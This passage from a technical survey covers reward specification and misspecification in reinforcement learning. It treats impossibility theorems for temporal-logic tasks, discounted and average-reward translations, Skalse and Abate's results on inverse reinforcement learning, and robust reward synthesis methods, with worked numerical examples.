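samples. For a 90% chance of success, that is about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment. This holds even if the learner can try any action in any state whenever it likes.

Yang and colleagues cover all non-finitary formulas by showing that each has a run for which, at every stage, a different continuation would change whether the formula is satisfied. The run may satisfy the formula but always be able to violate it, or violate the formula but always be able to recover. They then build a similar pair of environments around that run. In experiments with existing algorithms, including one by Hahn and colleagues, the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate also rose steeply as p fell.

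Model errors cause the same problem even without learning. Littman and colleagues consider a task of staying in a good state forever, with two actions that keep the agent there with probabilities p₁ and p₂ per step. If p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.9999, the first action always succeeds and the second is certain to fail eventually. A designer who swaps the two values is off by only 0.0001 in each estimate, but chooses a policy that succeeds with probability 0 instead of 1.

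With discounted rewards, by contrast, the simulation lemma guarantees that a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is nearly optimal in the real environment. Alur and colleagues call a task with this property robust. They use the fact that discounted rewards are robust and safety tasks are not to prove a second impossibility theorem: no translation from safety tasks to discounted rewards can guarantee that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is nearly optimal for the task. Such a guarantee would make the safety task robust too. The theorem holds even if the translation changes the environment, for instance by adding memory or an exit, as long as the agent can simulate the new environment without knowing T and each simulated step uses at most one real step.

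This second theorem resembles the learning result but is separate from it. The accuracy that a robust translation requires may vary between environments, whereas a task is learnable only if a single sample size works in all of them.

### Deadlines and minimum probabilities

Finitary tasks avoid both kinds of impossibility. For the task "reach the goal within 100 steps", a reward machine can count steps and record whether the agent has arrived. It gives a reward of 1 at step 100 if the agent has arrived by then, and 0 in all other cases. Because every nonzero reward comes at step 100, a policy's value is γ¹⁰⁰ times its probability of success. The reward is therefore faithful for every T and every positive γ, though at γ = 0.9 all values are below 0.00003, which would make learning difficult.

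However, the deadline changes the task. In the slow/fast example, the slow action arrives within 100 steps with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which exceeds 0.9 only if q is above about 0.023. Below that, the fast action is correct. This threshold follows from the deadline the designer chose, whereas the earlier one was a side effect of γ.

A designer who wants to keep the original task can instead assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that can guarantee its results given such a minimum. In the slow/fast example, a minimum of 0.01 means q is either zero or at least 0.01, so the reward of 1 on arrival works for every γ above about 0.9989.

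The same assumption makes a lower γ usable. At γ = 0.99, the slow action is worth 0 if q is zero and at least 0.50 if q is 0.01 or more. A penalty of 6 for the pit makes the fast action worth 0.3, between those two values, so the agent always chooses correctly. The minimum on q also limits how much data a learner needs. If q is at least 0.01, the chance of seeing no arrivals in 299 trials is below 5%.

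A wrong assumption does limited damage in this example. If q is really 0.001, the slow action is worth only 0.09, so the agent chooses the fast one and succeeds with probability 0.9 instead of 1. Declaring a minimum is harder to justify for rare hazards, since a designer may never have seen an event that happens once in a million steps.

### Discounted logics

Another response is to change the logic. Littman and colleagues wanted a way to specify tasks that would carry over from one environment to another, and they motivate it with an example where ordinary rewards fail. The task is to avoid bad states until reaching the goal. One route always passes through a bad state before reaching the goal. The other avoids bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in a different bad state forever. The second route is better for every p below 1, because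 the first never completes the task.

With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 at the goal and a charge of r for each step in a bad state, the second route wins only if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

Any r above 0.16 works at p = 0.1, but no positive r works at p = 0.3. A stuck agent receives the penalty at every step, for a total of five times the single penalty on the first route, so raising r at p = 0.3 makes the second route worse relative to the first.

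Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function creates the right incentives at p = 0.3, except one that rewards the agent for entering bad states. This is true only if both bad states have the same reward. A penalty of 1 for the bad state on the first route and 0 for the other works for every p below 1. Requiring equal rewards is still sensible if the reward is supposed to follow from the labels, because a designer who has to set a separate penalty for each state is again tailoring the reward to one environment.

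One alternative is geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which each temporal operator has a small probability e of expiring at every step. "Eventually goal" succeeds if the agent reaches the goal before the operator expires, and "always safe" succeeds if the agent stays safe until then. A program turns the formula into a small process that tracks progress, and combines it with the environment. The run ends as soon as the formula succeeds or fails, with a reward of 1 for success. In the example with two routes, the first route fails at its bad state and earns nothing, so the second is better at every p below 1. Tracking progress adds states, and grid worlds with 25 states grow to 98 when the task is to reach a red square without touching a blue one and then go to a green one.

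Expiry also makes tasks less sensitive to model error. If the task expires with probability e per step and the agent leaves the safe state with probability d per step, the probability of satisfying "always safe" is roughly e/(e + d). With e = 0.1, raising d from 0 to 0.001 lowers this probability from 1 to about 0.99. In ordinary LTL, the same change lowers it from 1 to 0.

GLTL does not solve the slow/fast problem, though. The probability of reaching the goal before expiry equals the discounted value with γ = 1 − e, so with e = 0.01 the agent still prefers the fast action whenever q is below 0.083. The formula means the same thing in every environment, but it always includes a random deadline about 100 steps away. If the agent is also trained with a discount factor of 0.99, the two discount factors multiply and the threshold rises to about 0.15.

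Littman and colleagues note that others had already put discounting into temporal logic. Almagor and colleagues, for example, defined a version of "eventually" that is worth less the longer the agent takes.

### Average reward with memory

For reachability tasks, maximising the long-run average reward per step avoids the problem caused by discounting. Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on, even if the agent leaves the goal. A run's average reward is 1 if it ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected average reward equals its probability of success, whatever T is. In the slow/fast example, the slow action's expected average reward is 1 for every positive q and 0 at q = 0, while the fast action's is 0.9. Swapping the two rewards gives a machine for safety tasks.

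Maximizing average reward can fail on tasks such as "visit the charging station infinitely often". Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends at the station. One action has a 0.9 probability of taking the agent to the station permanently and a 0.1 probability of taking it to a dead end where it never reaches the station. Another action always leads to a loop that passes the station once every hundred steps. The expected average rewards per step are 0.9 and 0.01, so the agent chooses the first action, although only the second is certain to satisfy the task.

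Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine that reads only the labels can avoid this in every environment. Any suitable machine must give a higher average reward for constant visits than for none. Its memory is finite, so if visits are rare enough, its average reward can come arbitrarily close to the average for no visits. The theorem does not rule out a machine built for a particular set of states and actions.

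Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, obtain a positive result by restricting both the tasks and the environments. They consider tasks that no finite sequence of events can violate, which includes visiting the station infinitely often but excludes safety. They also assume the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Under these conditions a task is satisfied with probability either 0 or 1, so the agent never has to weigh a 90% chance against certainty. The slow/fast example does not meet these conditions because the agent cannot leave the pit, and the charging-station counterexample also depends on a dead end.

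Combining an environment with an automaton can create dead ends, because the automaton may get stuck even if the agent does not. Kazemi and colleagues design their reward machines to prevent this. They prove that the resulting algorithm, which does not require knowledge of T, converges to an optimal policy without ever resetting the environment. In their tests it converged reliably, including on problems where earlier methods failed because of such dead ends. Convergence in the limit is compatible with Yang and colleagues' theorem, which concerns guarantees after a limited number of samples.

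A faithful average reward is as sensitive to model error as the task it expresses. Suppose the designer in the slow/fast example believes that q is 0.0001 when it is really zero. An agent that plans with this model and maximises the average reward waits forever, and its chance of success is 0 instead of 0.9. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the agent would choose the fast action under either value of q. If q really were 0.0001, this choice would lower its chance of success only from 1 to 0.9.

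## What misspecification theorems from reward learning imply

Perturbation bounds guarantee that a synthesised reward with a positive margin still satisfies its task constraints under any small enough error in T or γ. Two theorems about inverse reinforcement learning show that even an arbitrarily small error can leave a learner with a badly wrong reward. These results are compatible because they apply to different sets of rewards.

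### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner watches an agent and looks for a reward that explains its behaviour. The learner needs a behavioural model, which is a rule that assigns a policy to every possible reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list the three most common models:

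- optimality: the agent takes only optimal actions
- Boltzmann rationality: the agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes
- maximal causal entropy: the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for choosing randomly

In the near/far example, far beats near by 0.18 at A, so a Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 10 would choose far about 86% of the time.

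The learner uses the model to infer, from the observed policy, a reward that would produce it. All three models contain T and γ, and the learner may be wrong about either. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future differ widely, so a learner can rarely be sure of a person's γ. The linear program for synthesis also computes a reward from a description of behaviour using an assumed T and γ, so theorems about errors in inference might apply to it.

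### Two changes that behaviour does not reveal

Potential shaping, which Skalse and Abate credit to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), starts from an arbitrary number Φ(s) for each state. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s'. Over a whole run, almost everything cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Shaping with a potential Φ changes every policy's start-state value by the same amount, so the policies keep their order. It also leaves a Boltzmann-rational agent's choice probabilities unchanged, because it subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in s.

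Next-state redistribution applies when rewards may depend on where an action leads. It changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps their average under T the same. Suppose the robot gets an extra 2 when it finds the better part on a trip from A, and loses 18 when it finds the shelf empty. With p = 0.9, these changes average 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0, so the robot's behaviour does not change. Redistribution can also change the reward for an impossible transition by any amount.

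Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in an environment exactly when shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant turn one into the other. A learner that correctly assumes Boltzmann rationality and knows β, T and γ can therefore recover the true ranking of policies in that environment from unlimited data, but it cannot tell which of the equivalent rewards the agent has.

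### The STARC distance

To measure how wrong a learned reward is, we need a distance between rewards. Comparing them entry by entry does not work because it puts R and 1,000R far apart, although they order all policies the same way, and 0.001R and −0.001R close together, although they order policies in opposite ways.

The STARC distance removes these irrelevant differences first. Skalse and Abate define the version they use in three steps:

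1. Among all rewards that differ from R by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The answer is 0 if the rewards order all policies alike and 1 if they order them in opposite ways. For example, take an environment with one state and three actions. Shaping can only add a constant to all three rewards, so the first step subtracts their average. A reward of (1, 0, 0) becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and a reward of (1, 1, 0) becomes (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). The angle between these vectors is 60 degrees, which gives a distance of exactly 0.5. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but under their formula orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart.)

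The STARC distance also bounds how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the value under R₁ by at most a constant times the distance, as a fraction of the gap in R₁ value between the best and worst policies. In the worst case, the loss is at least another constant times the distance, measured the same way. Any other distance with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

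The distance depends on T and γ, as the policy ordering does. Two rewards can be at distance 0 under one discount factor and distance 1 under another.

### The two theorems

Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model robust to a given error if the learned reward is always within a fixed distance of the true one. They also require the learned reward to be within this distance when the model is correct, and the model to be able to explain every policy that the observed agent might follow.

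Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4 shows that if potential shaping never changes a model's predictions and the learner's discount factor γ differs from the agent's, no limit below 0.5 on the error in the learned reward holds. Theorem 5 shows the same for incorrect transition probabilities when next-state redistribution never changes the model's predictions. Both results hold however small the mismatch in γ or the transition probabilities is. All three standard models have both invariances, and Skalse and Abate expect most other sensible models to have them too. Theorem 4 excludes only environments where actions never affect the next state, like the toy environment with a left and a right state.

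The proof of Theorem 4 uses a reward that consists only of potential shaping. Let the agent's discount factor be γ₂, and let R(s, a, s') = γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s). Every policy then has the same value under γ₂, and the same is true of −R, so the agent behaves identically under both rewards. If distance is measured with a different discount factor, then for a suitable Φ, R ranks some policies above others and −R reverses the ranking, so the two rewards are at distance 1. The learner receives the same policy in both cases and returns a single reward, which must be at least 0.5 from at least one of them.

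If we measure distance with γ₂, the problem now comes from the learner's model, which uses a different discount factor, γ₁. Some reward made of shaping under γ₁ is indistinguishable from its negative under this model, although the two are opposites under γ₂. The proof of Theorem 5 has the same structure, with a reward whose average is 0 under one set of transition probabilities and 1 under another.

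By contrast, the Boltzmann and entropy models are robust to any error in β, the parameter that controls how random the agent is. Getting β wrong only multiplies the learned reward by a positive constant, which leaves the ordering of policies unchanged.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that a learner with the wrong T or γ is not guaranteed to recover exactly the right optimal policies. They added that the results would "presumably" be similar if the assumed values were close to the real ones, and left the question to later work. The 2024 theorems show that this does not hold for every reward.

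In their longer article on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate also consider a learner that makes no modelling error. They prove that even if this learner knows the agent's T and γ exactly, the rewards that fit the behaviour can be at distance 1 from each other under any other T or γ (again excluding environments where actions never affect the next state). More data from the original environment would not help, because it lacks the information needed to tell these rewards apart.

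### Why a tiny error is enough

An appendix to the 2024 paper explains the discount theorem with the three-state detour described earlier. Shaping by x under γ = 0.9 adds 0.01x to the value of the detour at γ = 0.89. If the direct route was better by 0.5, the detour becomes better once x exceeds 50. If the detour was better by 0.5, any x below −50 makes the direct route better.

The same thing happens in larger environments. If shaping uses γ but the agent discounts with γ', the additions no longer cancel completely:

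Σ_t γ'^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ') Σ_t γ'^t Φ(s_{t+1})

In effect, the agent receives an extra reward of (γ − γ')Φ(s') whenever it enters a state s'. Because Φ can be any function of the state, this extra reward can favour any states. A smaller difference between γ and γ' only means that Φ must be larger for the extra reward to outweigh the original reward.

For transitions, Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a square grid whose edges wrap around. (This part of the appendix explains Theorem 5 but calls it Theorem 4 by mistake.) On the normal grid, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. On the slippery grid, it moves straight or along either neighbouring diagonal with equal probability, so choosing right takes it right, up-right or down-right. Here is one pair of rewards that shows the effect, with numbers chosen for this illustration:

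| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, both rewards give an average of 1 for choosing right, −1 for choosing left and 0 for choosing up or down, so nobody could tell them apart by watching an agent there. On the normal grid, the first reward gives 3 for choosing right and the second gives −3, so agents trained on them would go in opposite directions.

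This is a large change in T, and the second reward is robust to smaller ones. If the agent moves straight with probability k, choosing right earns 3 − 6k on average, which stays positive until k rises from a third to a half. For a rise of only 0.01 to make the average negative, the rewards would have to be about −66 for moving straight right and about 34.5 for moving diagonally right, which still average 1 on the slippery grid. A smaller error can reverse the agent's preference only if the rewards are larger and nearly cancel.

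### What carries over to synthesis

A linear program for policy tasks cannot detect these two changes either. Its constraints compare start-state values, and shaping shifts all of those values by the same amount, while redistribution leaves them unchanged. If one reward realises a set of acceptable policies or a policy ordering, every reward derived from it by shaping or redistribution does too, with the same margin. Without a limit on the size of rewards, the program does not rule out the fragile ones.

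Suppose a strict constraint ranks π₁ above π₂, and the agent's discount factor is γ' instead of γ. If the two policies visit some state with different discounted frequencies under γ', a large enough potential of the right sign on that state reverses their order. Likewise, if one transition row changes and the two policies use it with different frequencies, a large enough redistribution on that row reverses their order. So for almost any policy task and any error, some reward satisfies the task in the designer's model but fails in the real environment.

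Constraints on trajectory orderings exclude many reward adjustments that constraints on policies allow. Shaping changes the return of an n-step trajectory by γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the trajectory ends. Redistribution changes the returns of individual trajectories even when the average stays the same. In the near/far example, a designer who ranks "far, ending in D" below "near" cannot freely move reward from F to D.

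### What does not carry over

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent has a true reward and counts any other policy ordering as an error. Synthesis succeeds if the reward satisfies the stated constraints, so two rewards that are far apart can both be correct. In the environment with one state and three actions, suppose the task is to make the first action the only optimal one. The rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) both do this, although their STARC distance is about 0.82. A designer could use either, but a learner that inferred one when the other was the true reward would exceed the 0.5 limit.

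The designer also knows the synthesised reward, and so can check it for large terms that cancel, calculate where it fails and choose another one. A learner has to allow for the possibility that the person it watches has a strange reward full of such terms.

This advantage depends on the task staying the same after the environment changes. A list of acceptable policies leaves out the designer's reasons for them, as the near/far example showed. Working out what the designer would want in the new environment is an inference problem, so the transfer theorems apply in full. If the list is consistent with several possible reasons, no method can determine from the list alone which ones the designer had.

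### All rewards or one reward

For any one reward with a positive margin, the perturbation bounds give an error small enough to be harmless. Skalse and Abate show that, for a given error, there is a reward that it ruins. These claims are compatible because the size of a harmless error can differ between rewards.

In the detour example, suppose the direct route earns 0.5, the detour earns nothing, and the agent must take the direct route at γ = 0.9. We then shape the detour by x as before. To compare the results fairly, we divide each reward function by its largest entry, which is the x that shaping subtracts from the second leg.

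| x | Choice reverses when γ falls below | Margin after division |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.899 | 0.001 |

Every row tolerates some error, but no single tolerance covers all possible rows because x has no upper limit. The last column falls at the same rate as the tolerance, so a designer who keeps rewards between −1 and 1 can tell from a small margin that the tolerance is small. If the designer also requires a minimum margin, one tolerance covers every remaining reward.

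The proof of Theorem 4 depends on rewards made only of shaping, which a solver would reject. Such a reward gives every policy the same value under the discount factor that defines it, so its margin is zero and it cannot satisfy any strict constraint. The learner has to consider these rewards because an agent might be indifferent between all policies.

Limiting the size of rewards without requiring a margin is not enough. Skalse and Abate show this for a related problem, in which the learner knows T and γ but observes the agent's policy with slight error. They prove that no limit below 1 holds for any behavioural model that changes continuously with the reward, even if all rewards have the same Euclidean length. They take a tiny reward and its negative, and add the same large shaping term to both to reach the required length. The two resulting rewards are numerically almost identical and produce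 almost identical behaviour, but they rank policies in opposite orders. In synthesis, these would be rewards of normal size with a negligible margin.

The 2023 paper's assumption about close parameters therefore holds for any fixed reward and a strict task. The 2024 theorems show that determining how close the parameters must be requires some knowledge of the reward.

### Restricting the reward class

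Skalse and Abate suggest that their theorems might not apply to a learner that considers only a restricted class of rewards. The class could not contain two rewards that look alike under one T or γ but differ under another. This works for inference only if the true reward belongs to the class. A designer has no true reward to recover, but the restricted class may contain no reward that realises the task, or only rewards that do so with a small margin.

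An obvious restriction is to let rewards depend on the state and action but not on the next state, as the linear program usually does. Redistribution then has nothing to work on, so the proof of Theorem 5 no longer applies. However, Skalse and Abate note that a combination of shaping and redistribution survives. For any Φ, the designer can replace R(s, a) with

R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s' | s, a)Φ(s') − Φ(s)

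This is shaping in expectation. The new reward still depends only on the state and action, and it preserves the ordering of policies. But its formula now contains T as well as γ, so an error in either can prevent the added terms from cancelling.

The table uses the near/far example to show what each restriction achieves. It starts from the reward N = 0.54, F = 1 and D = −1. Each row after the first adds something that cancels exactly at γ = 0.9 and the original probabilities. With those settings, far beats near by 0.18 at A in every row, and near beats far by 0.18 at B. The last two columns give far's advantage over near at A after one small change.

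| Rewards may depend on | What the designer adds | p at A falls to 0.89 | γ falls to 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | nothing | 0.162 | 0.172 |
| State, action and next state | 2 if a trip from A finds the better part, −18 if it does not | −0.038 | 0.172 |
| State and action | 20 for the better part, −16.2 for choosing far at A, −12.6 for choosing far at B | −0.018 | −0.008 |
| Outcome | 18 for near, 20 for both outcomes of far | 0.162 | −0.028 |

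A negative entry means that the robot chooses "near" at A and the task fails. Making the reward independent of the next state does not protect against a small error in p. Rewarding only outcomes does, because the robot reaches the same outcomes from A and B with different probabilities, so an adjustment that treats the better part and the empty shelf differently cannot cancel out at both A and B. The reward is still vulnerable to changes in γ. Limiting the size of rewards to 1 would reduce the margin in the last three rows to 0.01 or less, so a solver that maximises the margin would avoid all three.

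To study the discount factor, Skalse and Abate consider rewards that are nonzero for only one transition. No two different rewards of this kind differ by potential shaping, so Theorem 4 no longer applies. They explain in their 2023 paper that the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal for these rewards. This is true if transitions are deterministic, because the agent takes the shortest route to the rewarded transition, or avoids it for as long as possible if the reward is negative.

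When outcomes are uncertain, the best action can depend on the discount factor even if only one transition is rewarded. In the slow/fast example, suppose the agent is rewarded only for one last step, which it takes after reaching the goal by either action. With q = 0.1, the fast action is better at γ = 0.9 and the slow one is better at γ = 0.99. A designer who rewards a single transition therefore still has to check the discount factor.

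Some positive results combine a restricted class with other assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the size of the reward's parameters and assumes an expert who chooses somewhat randomly. If a nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new dynamics about as well as the expert's own behaviour allows. This does not contradict Theorems 4 and 5, because the error is in the model of the expert, not in T or γ.

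Learners can also observe the same agent in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that rewards transfer when the transition matrices of these environments are linearly independent, even if the learner cannot identify the reward completely. Reward synthesis can similarly pool constraints from several settings. Adding the constraints for γ = 0.89 to the near/far program would exclude the last two rewards in the table, but a designer would have to know in advance which changes to include.

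Economists who estimate preferences from choices often avoid the ambiguity by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that they can fix the reward of one reference action in every state, which leaves only one reward that fits the choices. In the near/far example, suppose near is the reference action at A and B, with a reward of 0, and the outcomes also earn 0. The reward that fits is then 0.18 for choosing far at A and −0.18 for choosing it at B.

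Like an allowed-action reward, this one directly rewards the designer's choices. It therefore realises the task at every p and γ, but it would mislead an economist trying to predict what the robot's owner would prefer if the distant shelf were nearly always empty.

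## Design methods that build in tolerance

The linear program treats the designer's estimates of T and γ as exact, even though some are more reliable than others. In the near/far example, suppose the designer has seen few trips from A and knows only that p, the chance of finding the better part, is at least 0.76 there. Many trips from B have shown that p is at most 0.72 there. The original reward makes the robot switch to far at p = 0.8, so it fails if p at A is 0.76 and leaves a wider margin than necessary at B. A threshold of 0.74 would work across both ranges.

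### Optimising for the worst transitions

Robust synthesis looks for such a reward directly. Let U be the set of all transition probabilities that the designer considers possible. With every reward between −1 and 1, the problem is to

maximise ε subject to R·(ρ_good − ρ_bad) ≥ ε for every T in U

for every pair of policies that the task compares, where both occupancies depend on T. The method suits strict comparisons, because exact ties rarely hold across a whole range of T.

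As in the pooled program, the rewards that satisfy all the constraints form a convex set, whatever shape U has. The trouble is that U usually contains infinitely many T, so the designer adds constraints only as they turn out to matter:

1. Start a list with the best estimate of T.
2. Find the reward with the largest margin ε over every T on the list, as when pooling a finite list of environments.
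3. For each comparison, search U for the T at which this reward gives the smallest gap.
4. If no gap is below ε, stop. Otherwise, add the T from each failed comparison to the list and return to step 2.

In the example, the first pass gives the original reward, with N = 0.54 and a margin of 0.18. Step 3 shows that far is worth only 0.468 at A when p = 0.76, which is 0.072 less than near. When p = 0.72, the gap at B shrinks to 0.144. The second pass gives N = 0.432, F = 1 and D = −1, with a margin of 0.036. The smallest gaps are now both 0.036, so the loop stops.

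Each pass also bounds the best robust margin, which shows the designer how far the loop still has to go. The ε from step 2 is an upper bound because it takes only part of U into account. The current reward achieves the smallest gap from step 3 throughout U, so that gap is a lower bound. If ε falls to zero, no reward works for the whole of U. The loop always finishes if the designer accepts a small shortfall in step 4.

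### Why the worst case is hard to find

Step 3 was easy here because each gap depends on only one probability. In general, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities, and the difference between two such ratios can have several local minima. A search that improves T gradually may settle on one that is not the lowest. The loop would then stop too early and return a reward that fails somewhere in U.

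*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) explains that finding the worst T for a single policy is efficient when U is "rectangular", meaning that each row of transition probabilities varies within its own range, independently of the others. Lowering the value of one state then never raises the value of another, so standard planning methods can find the worst row for every state. If U can link rows in arbitrary ways, even deciding whether one policy's worst value stays above a given number is NP-complete.

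Comparing two policies is hard even for rectangular sets. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) proves that finding the T that minimises the difference between two policies' values is NP-hard when U limits the L1 error of each row separately. Both policies may use the same row, so a change that hurts one may hurt the other too.

Comparing only policies that differ in a single state, as the linear program does, is still hard. The following argument for this is not from a published source. Suppose the acceptable action leads to room y and the forbidden action leads to room x. Both rooms open onto a network in which each room has one action, and the designer knows only which rooms that action might lead to. One exit from the network gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1.

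The forbidden action does best when x leads to the good exit and y leads to the bad one. The two routes must never meet, because each room has only one row of transition probabilities, so routes that met would continue to the same exit. Finding two such routes in a network of one-way corridors is a standard NP-complete problem, and the worst-case search would have to solve it when γ is close enough to 1.

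### Shortcuts that remain safe

A designer can avoid the hard search by requiring the acceptable policy's lowest value over U to exceed the unacceptable policy's highest value over U by at least ε. Both values can be computed efficiently when U is rectangular, and the problem is still convex in R. A reward that passes this test is safe, but the test may reject good rewards because it allows T to differ between the two policies.

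In an example from Petrik and colleagues, two policies pass through the same uncertain state, which is worth either 10 or −10, and one of them earns 1 more beforehand. That policy is better by exactly 1 under every possible T. The test still rejects it, because its lowest value, −9, is below the other policy's highest value, 10.

The search is also easier if the designer knows the transitions under the acceptable policy, perhaps because the robot already follows it. Petrik and colleagues show that comparing two policies is tractable when the transitions under one are known, because that policy's value is then constant. In reward synthesis, each fringe policy differs from an acceptable policy in only one state, so each comparison has only one uncertain row of the transition matrix. In the worst case, that row puts as much probability on the most valuable next states as its range allows.

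Designers can also shrink U by using what they know about the environment. In a battery-trading problem with 1,000 state-action pairs, Petrik and colleagues modelled the battery from physics, which left only the transitions between ten price levels uncertain. Goyal and Grand-Clement write each row as a fixed mixture of a few shared distributions and let only those distributions vary. If a worn motor makes a robot slip everywhere, for example, this model changes all the affected rows together. Finding a policy's worst-case value remains efficient if the shared distributions vary independently.

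### Errors about the agent

A reward can also fail because the designer has misjudged the agent. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem as a game between a leader and a follower. The follower already has a reward function. The leader adds nonnegative rewards to certain states, up to a fixed total budget, and the follower then maximises the combined reward. In their network security examples, a defender places decoys and scores when an attacker reaches one. The leader wants the follower to adopt whichever policy gives the leader the highest payoff, but does not specify that policy.

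They consider three kinds of uncertainty about the follower:

- it may break ties against the leader
- it may value the added rewards slightly differently from what the leader intended
- it may choose slightly worse policies some of the time

One of their examples is a small grid with two goals, worth 3 and 2 to the follower. The leader can place a decoy worth up to 1 on the way to the lesser goal. If the decoy is worth 1, both routes are worth 3, so the leader's payoff is 1 or 0 depending on how the follower breaks the tie. A budget slightly above 1 would let the leader avoid the tie.

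The standard method finds an allocation by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program where some unknowns must be whole numbers. The whole-number unknowns are needed because, for each state and action, either the follower never takes that action there or the action is optimal. The program assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The robust method of Wu and colleagues keeps the payoff this program finds and then maximises a margin c, where the follower's chosen behaviour stays optimal as long as the added rewards change by less than c in total. Checking the cases where one added reward alone rises or falls by c is enough, because any smaller combined change is a weighted average of these cases.

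They prove that an allocation with a positive margin exists exactly when the leader can reach the best payoff without spending the whole budget. They also prove that without such an allocation, the leader cannot guarantee that payoff when the follower may break ties either way. Both results assume that the leader scores only at the states where it can add rewards.

They tested both methods on two grids and a network, each with a budget of 4. The last two columns give the leader's payoff under the standard and the robust allocation.

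| Test | Best payoff | Margin c | Spent: standard, robust | Unfavourable ties: standard, robust | Slightly irrational follower: standard, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.087 | 3.72, 3.99 | 0.398, 0.433 | 0.324, 0.433 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.061 | 2.90, 4.00 | 0.494, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.495 |
| Attack network | 0.655 | 1.333 | 1.22, 4.00 | 0.248, 0.655 | 0.446, 0.655 |

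Against an ideal follower, the robust allocation gives the leader the same payoff as the standard one but uses more of the budget. It makes a large difference in the network and almost none in the larger grid, where the standard allocation may already have had a positive margin. It also protects against only a limited degree of irrationality. When the follower was much more random, the robust allocation on the larger grid gave the leader a payoff of only 0.001, although a leader who knew how random the follower was could have obtained 0.194. Computing the margin took 10 to 20 steps of up to six minutes each on a laptop.

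These guarantees do not cover errors in T. The agent slips sideways on a fifth of its moves in both grids, but the leader knows this probability exactly.

### Teaching a policy with a margin

Researchers who study policy teaching look for the smallest change to an existing reward that makes an agent adopt a chosen target policy. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats this change as an attack on learning agents, but a designer can use the same calculation. It leaves the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged and lowers the rewards for other actions.

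Consider a policy that follows the target policy π except for taking action a in state s, and let d be its discounted number of visits to s. Its value falls short of the target policy's by d times V^π(s) − Q^π(s, a), where Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking a once and then following π. Lowering the reward for a in s by Δ increases this shortfall by dΔ. For a margin of ε, the smallest sufficient reduction is therefore

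Δ(s, a) = max(0, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) + ε/d)

This requires d to be positive, and Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the agent reaches every state under every policy. They also show that any larger reduction works.

When the environment is unknown, the designer first collects data, then forms a set of plausible environments and requires the margin ε in all of them. Larger reductions are harmless, so the requirements of different environments cannot conflict. The designer can calculate the reduction that each plausible environment needs and use the largest for each state and action. Finding the exact maximum again involves a difference of two values, but an overestimate that takes the worst case of each value separately is good enough.

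In the near/far example with N = 0.54, F = 1 and D = −1, lowering the reward for near at A by 0.252 and for far at B by 0.036 gives a margin of at least 0.18 for every p at A above 0.76 and every p at B below 0.72. Rewards on outcomes alone could give a margin of only 0.036. The larger margin comes from penalising specific actions at specific points, so the reward partly copies the designer's policy.

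The term ε/d makes the required margin larger in rarely visited states. If the agent makes only 0.1 discounted visits to a state, the target action there must beat the others by ten times ε.

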